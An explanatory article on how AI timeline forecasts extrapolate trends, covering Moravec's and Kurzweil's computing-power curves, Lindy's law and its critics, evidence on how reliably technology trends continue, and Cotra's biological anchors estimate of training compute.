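# Trend extrapolation in AI timeline forecasts

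## What does extending a trend to date future AI involve?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some stated level, such as matching people at most intellectual work. Many of the best-known timelines rely at least partly on trend extrapolation. The forecaster fits a curve to years of measurements of some quantity and extends the curve to future dates. In the 1990s the usual quantity was the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy. Forecasters now also use the amount of computation needed to train a single AI system, scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks that a system can finish unaided.

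A forecaster who extends a trend must choose a quantity to measure, a curve to fit to the measurements, and a threshold. The threshold is the value of the quantity that stands for the milestone, the level of AI whose arrival the forecaster wants to predict. The forecast date is when the curve crosses the threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose that some measure of AI stands at 1 today and doubles every year, and that a forecaster expects human-level AI when it reaches 64. Getting from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, hence six years. In general,

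years to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value).

If the quantity doubles every year and the right threshold is 128 rather than 64, the wait grows by one year. If the right threshold is 64,000, a thousand times the forecaster's value, the wait grows by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. This reassures forecasters who are unsure of their threshold, and reasonably so when the doubling time is short. With a doubling time of three years, the same mistake adds about thirty years.

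The curve matters at least as much. If the measure doubles every two years instead of every year, it takes twelve years to go from 1 to 64 instead of six. If it adds 1 each year, it takes 63 years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before (superexponential growth), it takes about 3.7 years. If growth starts out exponential but levels off at 50 (an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid), the measure never reaches 64. Early data may not settle which curve is right, because a rise from 1 to 2 in the first year fits both doubling and adding 1 each year.

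Finally, the forecast depends on which quantity is extrapolated, since each has its own growth rate and needs its own threshold. A second measure of the same AI systems might also stand at 1, double every eight months, and have a threshold of 4,096. It would reach that threshold after twelve doublings, or eight years. Two forecasters, one using each measure, could therefore disagree by two years even if both had good data.

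Charts of such data usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the page multiplies the value by the same factor. The values 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced on this scale, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking. Yearly growth can also be converted to a doubling time. For example, a quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

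A forecaster who is unsure about any of the three choices should end up with a spread of dates. Forecasters usually summarize it with the median, the date by which they think the milestone is 50 percent likely to have arrived, but the median doesn't show how far the spread extends on either side. For example, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website that collects people's probability forecasts and scores their accuracy. In February 2025, its 1,499 forecasters had a combined median of April 2030. They also gave a one-in-four chance of a date before October 2026 and a one-in-four chance of a date after April 2038, so the late side of the spread was more than twice as wide as the early side.

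### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated all three choices explicitly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured the computing power that $1,000 could buy, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He based his threshold on the human retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. As support, he cited Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, since nobody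 had measured Kasparov's efficiency and one thirtieth is simply the figure that reconciles Deep Blue's power with Moravec's estimate for the brain.

He plotted the curve from 150 computers dating from 1900 to 1997. Their power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He extended the latest pace and expected suitable machines in the 2020s. The date depends heavily on which pace is extended. A personal computer of 1997 delivered a little over 100 MIPS, a millionth of his target, so about twenty doublings remained (a few more at a price of $1,000). At the three rates from his chart, twenty doublings would take until 2017 if power doubled every year, 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2037 if it doubled every two years.

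Moravec had been at this since the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set down how his date had moved.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
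| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved some forty years later between the first row and the third, mainly because he switched from estimating what the largest affordable project could build to estimating what an ordinary buyer could get. His higher brain estimate had little effect, since a tenfold higher threshold adds only a little over three doublings. Between the mid-1980s and the 1990s, he raised the requirement to ten times the power for a tenth of the price, which is nearly seven more doublings, but the date hardly moved because newer data had made his curve steeper. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he was still optimistic about what a large project could achieve and wrote that engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers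 and brains in ten years.

A harder question is whether computing power per dollar drives AI progress. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book, Moravec (1998) conceded that the machines AI researchers used had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. His curve rose steeply over those years as computers got cheaper, but research budgets per machine fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress follows the median researcher's computer, one shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had gone further and held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, in which case no trend in computing power could show when AI would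 arrive.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines by calculations per second per $1,000. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, so he fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. His threshold was an estimate of the human brain's capacity, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2023. Kurzweil remarked that even an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the brain estimate would shift the date by relatively few years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ for a brain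 simulation that reproduces only function and mentioned 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the detail of every neuron. Consistent with his remark, using 10¹⁹ in his formula moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031.

Kurzweil's forecast was less robust to the choice of curve. His earlier essay *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* used the same threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ but assumed that neural computers would improve by a factor of 1,000 every seven and a half years, which gave 2012. The different curve moved his date by eleven years, further than a thousandfold change in the threshold does.

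Dating the arrival of intelligent machines from either man's curve requires a further argument. Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power around 2020 and the software to be largely mastered by 2029. The nine-year gap comes from his expectation that scientists would have copied the brain's methods by then, not from the chart.

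### Input trends and output trends

Input trends track what developers put into AI, such as money, chips, computation for training and computing power per dollar. Output trends track what the finished systems can do, measured by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or the length of task they complete.

Inputs are easy to count, and some of the records go back a century, but a series of chip prices doesn't show how much computation intelligence needs. Moravec and Kurzweil based that threshold on the brain, and the "biological anchors" model of 2020 did so with more care. Outputs are closer to the milestone, but the records are short and tests stop being useful once models score near the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and its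 authors checked, gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The best models went from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the trend had little room to continue, and even a perfect score would not have meant human-level AI. One attraction of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability, is that it has no maximum.

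### Milestones

The threshold stands for a milestone, and forecasters use many. These come up most often.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence), or human-level AI | AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work; the exact wording differs between forecasts |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | A survey term; in recent surveys, machines that outperform people at every task |
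| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |
| Automated Coder | AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Roughly, AI for which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could have the best human team instead |
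| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for the Automated Coder and for superintelligence. This is good practice, because the date for one milestone is a poor guide to the date for another. The clearest evidence is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap in two ways. In their summary, they treat full automation as a more demanding target that also requires economic deployment. In their methods chapter, they list the gap as an effect of how the survey framed the question. On either explanation, a forecaster who gives 2047 for HLMI and another who gives 2116 for full automation may not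 disagree about AI.

A label alone does not specify what a forecast is about either. An older survey defined HLMI as machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task. Metaculus has one question on "weakly general AI" and another on "general AI", each with four tests. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the weaker milestone's tests include scoring well on a school mathematics exam and finding all 24 rooms of an old Atari game. The stronger milestone's tests include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify the machine, and using a robot to assemble a model car. An AI could write all of a company's software and still miss the stronger milestone because it could not assemble the car.

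Forecasters may also have different stages of the same development in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. When factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

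### Other ways to get a date

Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models centred on computation, and the extrapolation of empirical trends. A survey collects researchers' judgements, however each researcher reached them. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's probabilities and reward accuracy, though forecasts about AGI cannot be scored yet. Reasoning from mechanisms starts from what a task should require, such as the computation and data a brain uses to learn it, and needs no past trend in what AI can do. These categories overlap, since a computation-centred model also extends a trend and differs mainly in deriving its threshold from a theory.

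Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that extrapolating AI's capabilities works well for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal degree, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all, because scores near zero show no trend to extrapolate. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which includes neither programming nor question answering. One of his examples of the method is Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how much of the way to human level the field had come in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that the rest would take a century or more. Erdil classes Kurzweil as reasoning from first principles because he used an estimate of the brain's computing power, although Kurzweil got his date by extrapolating a trend. Erdil's own estimate also combines the two methods. He treats the computation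 that evolution might have used as an upper bound on the computation needed to find brain-like algorithms, and gets roughly a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, before allowances that would raise it. He assumes that the total computation used for AI will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade.

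## Why assume that a trend will continue?

A fitted curve describes past measurements. To get a date from it, a forecaster must also assume that the trend will last until it reaches the threshold. Critics often object that every exponential eventually turns into a sigmoid. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

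Alexander accepts that every trend ends. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then slows as fewer people are left to infect, and finally stops. But growth that must eventually stop may still pass a given level first, so a critic who wants to rule out a milestone has to show that growth will stop before reaching it.

He thinks the best way to find out whether a trend will continue is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible can estimate when cases will level off. AI forecasters have only part of such a model. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but they are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data. Models improve predictably with more computation and data, but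 nobody knows quite why these scaling laws hold, so nobody can be sure that they will continue to.

For someone with no model, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifetime will probably last about as long again as it already has. He imagines a walker passing a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote, and calculates a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two more years.

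In his view, anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level must either produce a model of the process and explain where existing models go wrong, or admit to having no model and explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

### The arithmetic of Lindy's law

The 22 percent comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a trend will last T years in all, and that an observer meets it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The trend ends within another s years if T is at most t + s, which means that the fraction is at least t/(t + s). So

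chance that the trend ends within s years = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s).

With t = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22 percent. The chance reaches one half when s equals t, so the median is seven more years. The trend has a one-in-four chance of ending within two years and four months, and the same chance of lasting more than 21 more years.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied this reasoning to the Berlin Wall when he visited it in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50 percent chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

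Alexander first states the law as an average (a process will continue "on average" as long as it already has) and later as a median. The difference matters because, under the formula above, very long lives are common enough to make the average remaining life infinite. A seven-year-old trend, for example, has one chance in ten of lasting another 63 years and one in a hundred of lasting another 693.

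One version of the law does hold for averages. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives it by assuming that expected remaining life is proportional to age. Lifetimes then follow a power law in which long lives are rarer than under Gott's rule. If average remaining life equals age, the chance that a trend of age t breaks within s years is 1 − (t/(t + s))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40 percent chance of breaking within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years. Someone who takes "on average, another seven years" literally should therefore think an early break nearly twice as likely as Alexander does.

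*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives his figure independent support, because it reaches the same formula without assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. When time has no natural division into trials, the answer depends on the trial length chosen. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the chance of another ten quiet years is 2/3 if a trial is a decade, but 11/21 if a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half, which is what Lindy's law gives. More generally, after t quiet years, the chance of another s quiet years approaches t/(t + s).

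This derivation also helps explain why Lindy's law can hold even if trends don't get sturdier with age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect arises even if the risk of ending is constant or rising, as long as the observer is unsure how large that risk is. A trend that has lasted a long time is more likely to be one with a low risk of ending. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories but not for others, so it isn't safe to assume it everywhere.

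### When did the trend begin?

The formula needs an age, and AI progress has no agreed birthday. Here are three plausible ones.

| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of a break within two years | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest | 14 years | 12.5% | 14 years |
| 2019, Alexander's start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
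| April 2024, when Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores began to rise faster | 2.7 years | 43% | 2.7 years |

The choice of starting date changes the answer by a factor of more than three. Alexander tells forecasters to count the time since the trend last changed shape, which favours a late start. For Epoch's index, that would be April 2024. Someone extrapolating a quantity that didn't change course in 2024 could fairly count from an earlier date.

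A forecaster can also avoid picking a single date. Sevilla and Erdil give a version of their formula that counts earlier events. If a trend has changed n times in the last t years, including the change that began the period, the chance of no change in the next s years is (t/(t + s))ⁿ. With 2012 and 2024 as the changes, the chance of another within two years is 23 percent. If 2019 counts as a change too, it is 33 percent. Both figures lie between the extremes in the table, though the forecaster still has to decide what counts as a change.

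The formula also does not give the direction of the change. The change in April 2024 was an acceleration. A forecaster who treats the 22 percent as the chance that AI progress slows down leaves out the chance that it speeds up, which would bring the milestone closer.

### When does knowledge replace the default?

Caves, a physicist, thinks Gott's argument is invalid. To predict how long something will last, one needs a prior, meaning a view of how likely different lifetimes are before learning its age. Learning that it is seven years old rules out lifetimes shorter than seven years but doesn't change the relative odds of longer ones. Caves adds that a visitor who knows the Wall went up eight years ago is no longer at a random moment in its history. In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that the random-moment assumption is compatible with any prior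 and so can't support a particular one.

Gott's numbers follow from one specific prior, in which the probability of a lifetime T falls as 1/T². Caves shows that this is the right prior for someone who can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. That condition is hard to meet. For example, the formula gives a stranger celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. We would reject those odds because we know roughly how long people live. John D. Cook's *The Lindy effect* (2012) notes that the risk of dying rises with age for people, stays constant for decaying atoms, and falls with age for anything that obeys Lindy's law, as Cook thinks technologies do.

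AI forecasters know something about how long a trend can last. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 10 percent chance of lasting another 63 years. A quantity that doubles every year would grow by a factor of about nine billion billion in that time, and no budget or supply of electricity could keep up. Ruling out such long lifetimes makes an early end more likely. If a forecaster is certain that the trend can't last more than ten further years, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22 to 38 percent, and the median remaining lifetime falls from seven years to 2.9.

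Knowledge can also lower the estimate. If companies have already paid for the data centres that they will open over the next two years, the inputs are unlikely to stall in that time, and 22 percent may be too high. Alexander would probably agree with both adjustments, since he offers Lindy's law only for people who know nothing else. The 22 percent is therefore a starting point rather than anyone's best estimate, and a forecaster still has to adjust it for what is known about chips, power and money.

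The way trends are selected can also bias a forecast. People notice a trend after it has gone on long enough to be impressive, and many fads attract the most attention shortly before they fade. A forecaster who looks at a trend because it is at its height isn't observing it at a random moment, so the formula overstates how long the trend has left. Forecasters also choose among many possible measures of AI. If nine out of ten measures have already departed from their earlier trends, a forecaster who charts the tenth because it makes the best chart is showing a long straight run that is partly a result of selection. Precedents are selected too. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is famous because it lasted for decades, so a list of famous trends makes trends in general look more durable than they are.

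### Does the burden of proof fall on both sides?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who say that the trend will stop short of some level. He is right that "all exponentials become sigmoids" is not a forecast, because it gives no date. But people who predict continuation can bear the burden too. Under Lindy's law, a trend is more likely than not to continue only for periods shorter than its current age. If a trend has lasted seven years, its chance of lasting another ten is 7/17, or 41 percent. A forecaster whose curve reaches human-level AI in ten years therefore needs a positive reason to expect the trend to last that long.

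An argument from ignorance can also support the opposite conclusion when applied to a different question. The writer Freddie deBoer argues that people shouldn't expect a singularity or an apocalypse in their own lifetimes. He conservatively takes humans to have existed for 300,000 years, so a 100-year lifetime is one three-thousandth of that span. Alexander disputes the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. But Lindy's law has a similar implication when applied to the absence of human-level AI. Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years without human-level AI, so the formula gives an 11 percent chance that it arrives within ten years, and a median wait of another 80 years.

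These results conflict because they are based on different facts. "Scores have risen steadily for seven years" and "no machine has matched people in 80 years" are both true and both relevant to when AI will match people. Someone who prefers the first because it contains more information about the present is probably right, but that preference relies on a simple model of how AI develops, and the model needs to be defended.

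Forecasters also need to justify their choice of threshold. Even if a curve continues, Lindy's law gives no reason to believe that the level marked on the chart is human-level AI. So the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever makes the more specific claim. Critics who say that progress will stop by 2028 and forecasters who say that it will produce human-level AI by 2036 both need a model to support their claims.

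### How have trends in other fields behaved?

Whether continuation is a sensible default is partly an empirical question. Alexander offers cases in which forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend would level off. He uses a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra to show that the International Energy Agency, in its annual World Energy Outlook, repeatedly projected that the rapid growth in solar installations was about to flatten, but installations kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in national birth rates would slow, but they continued at about the same rate. Alexander thinks the decline may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, while births in Colombia and Chile were still falling. He also includes a sigmoid that a team from the Wharton business school fitted to AI data in early 2026, which newer models soon exceeded.

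These cases show that capable institutions can predict a levelling off too early, many times in a row. They don't show how often that happens, because Alexander collected only mistakes of this kind, which he presents as a "hall of fame". The cases also weaken his demand for a model, since the energy agency and the United Nations both used elaborate models and, by his account, would have made better forecasts by extending the past trend in a straight line.

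Airspeed is his example of a trend that did stop. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets as each earlier engine reached its limits, until the record reached about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph). The record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for a faster type of aircraft. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a more detailed history of airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. After that it rose by about 129 mph a year. At that pace, it would have risen by more than 6,000 mph in the fifty years since 1976, but it has not risen at all. Growth was fastest shortly before it stopped, so the acceleration was not a sign that the trend would continue.

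In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested on a large scale how reliable extrapolation usually is. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only the data available up to then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. In total they made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes in cost and for up to 20 years ahead.

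Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is that year's random shock. An ordinary straight-line fit treats a good year as a temporary departure, after which costs return to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent and the next year starts from the new level. A forecaster who believes in the random walk therefore extends the trend from today's value and not from the fitted line, and expects errors to build up as shocks accumulate.

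Farmer and Lafond derive how fast they should build up. With m past yearly changes and a forecast τ years ahead,

mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks with more data. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the fluctuations as well. Taking square roots gives the typical errors below.

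| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this persistence, the model matched the errors well at nearly every forecast length up to 20 years.

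These errors can be roughly converted into years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with yearly fluctuations usually about three quarters of the yearly improvement. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would therefore typically miss by about six years' worth of progress, or about eight with the larger errors they observed. With 16 yearly changes, it would typically miss by three to five years' worth. Many records of AI progress are closer to five years long than to 16. If AI behaves like these technologies, which it may not, a forecaster who extends such a record by ten years could easily be wrong by most of a decade.

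One forecast of solar panel prices used 33 years of data. The price per watt had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, and the forecast was that it would probably keep falling at that rate. The forecast still included about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

On the whole, Farmer and Lafond's results support assuming by default that a trend will continue. Some technologies in the data did change course, but the changes weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Using longer records also improved the forecasts, as one would expect if the underlying rates were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but it came from far fewer technologies.

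The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 by looking at each complete record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. A technology whose cost fell for a while and then rose again was less likely to be included. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, whose price showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone choosing in 1960 which technologies would keep improving might well have included nuclear power. Their data measure costs, and test scores or the abilities of AI systems may not behave in the same way.

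Knowing more about the process may not help much either. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount manufacturers have produced, which sounds more like an explanation than the passage of time does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and found that those based on production were only slightly better. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction. This is somewhat reassuring for a forecaster who has only a trend line. But production tends to rise over time, so the comparison can't show that knowing the mechanism is useless in general.

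Trends can also break upward, and AI Impacts wanted to measure these breaks. It defined a discontinuity as a sudden advance and expressed its size as the number of years of progress, at the previous rate, that arrived early. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called discontinuities of ten years or more "substantial" and those of a hundred or more "large", and marked a case as "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

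*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), which sums up an AI Impacts project, reports 88 substantial discontinuities in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These occurred in 12 of the trends and came from ten events. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Another five events produced smaller but still robust jumps. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that many details might change, but she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

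Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but the researchers treat that figure as a loose upper bound because they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which surveys 50 technologies, arrives at a lower figure. Its author counted 12 with a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes four in 50, or 8 percent. The author thought even that might be too high. Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' collection had a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet's result in 2012 was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years of the contest.

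That is reassuring about sudden leaps for someone who extends trends, but it has no bearing on whether trends stall, because AI Impacts counted only upward jumps. Its 88 discontinuities don't include the fifty years in which the airspeed record hasn't moved. Its histories do, however, contain several lasting changes of rate. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of printing. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Such a change disrupts a forecast more than a single jump does, because a jump shifts the expected date once, whereas a new rate shifts it further the more distant the milestone is.

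## How are dates derived from computing power?

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would be fast enough to run human-level AI. Later forecasters who start from computing power usually ask when somebody will be able to train it. In training, a developer runs a neural network on enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Forecasters measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

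The forecaster estimates how many FLOP it would take to train AI that reaches the milestone, projects how many the largest training run will use in each future year, and reads off the year in which the projection passes the requirement. The requirement itself falls over time, though, because researchers find better methods. Forecasters usually deal with this by fixing the requirement at what it would be with the methods of some base year, and counting later improvements as if they were extra computation. The result is called effective compute:

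effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Spending is what a developer pays for the largest training run. Computation per dollar rises as chips improve and get cheaper. Multiplying the two gives the physical computation, which an outsider can in principle count. Algorithmic efficiency is 1 in the base year and reaches 10 when developers need only a tenth of the FLOP for the same capability. Effective compute is the product of all three factors, so their yearly growth factors also multiply. If spending doubles in a year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

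Suppose that a milestone needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run so far, and that physical computation grows fivefold a year. Then

years to wait = 10 ÷ log₁₀(5 × yearly algorithmic gain).

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 14.3 |
| 3× | 15× | 8.5 |
| 6× | 30× | 6.8 |
| 16× | 80× | 5.3 |
| 60× | 300× | 4.0 |

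An error in the estimated compute requirement matters less when effective compute grows quickly. A tenfold error moves the date by about ten months if it grows 15-fold a year, and by nearly two years if it grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate forecasters expected in 2020.

### The biological anchors report

The most influential forecast of this kind was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she made six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

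The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. She set her median for this anchor about a thousand times higher because AI needs much more experience than people do. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, learned from about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, practised for 10,000 lifetimes.

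The highest anchor is the computation performed over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first nervous systems appeared, with 10²¹ animals alive at any moment. Because most of those animals have been tiny, she gave each one the computing power of a nematode worm, 10,000 FLOP per second. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than for a human lifetime.

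Three anchors in between assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, and use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the network does for each second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. H can be about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, and may be a year for one learning to carry out year-long projects. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so H alone can raise the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude. Cotra named H as her largest source of uncertainty.

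The remaining anchor, based on the human genome, replaces the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with about 750 million, one for each byte of information in the genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, but thought the genome might indicate how many long training examples a more ordinary network would need.

| Anchor | Typical requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
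|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Between the rows above and below | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, Cotra ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the amount AlphaStar had used, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, and she reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. She said the weights were her own judgement. She thought someone could defend a weight of 25 percent for the last row, and for that case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive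 this century.

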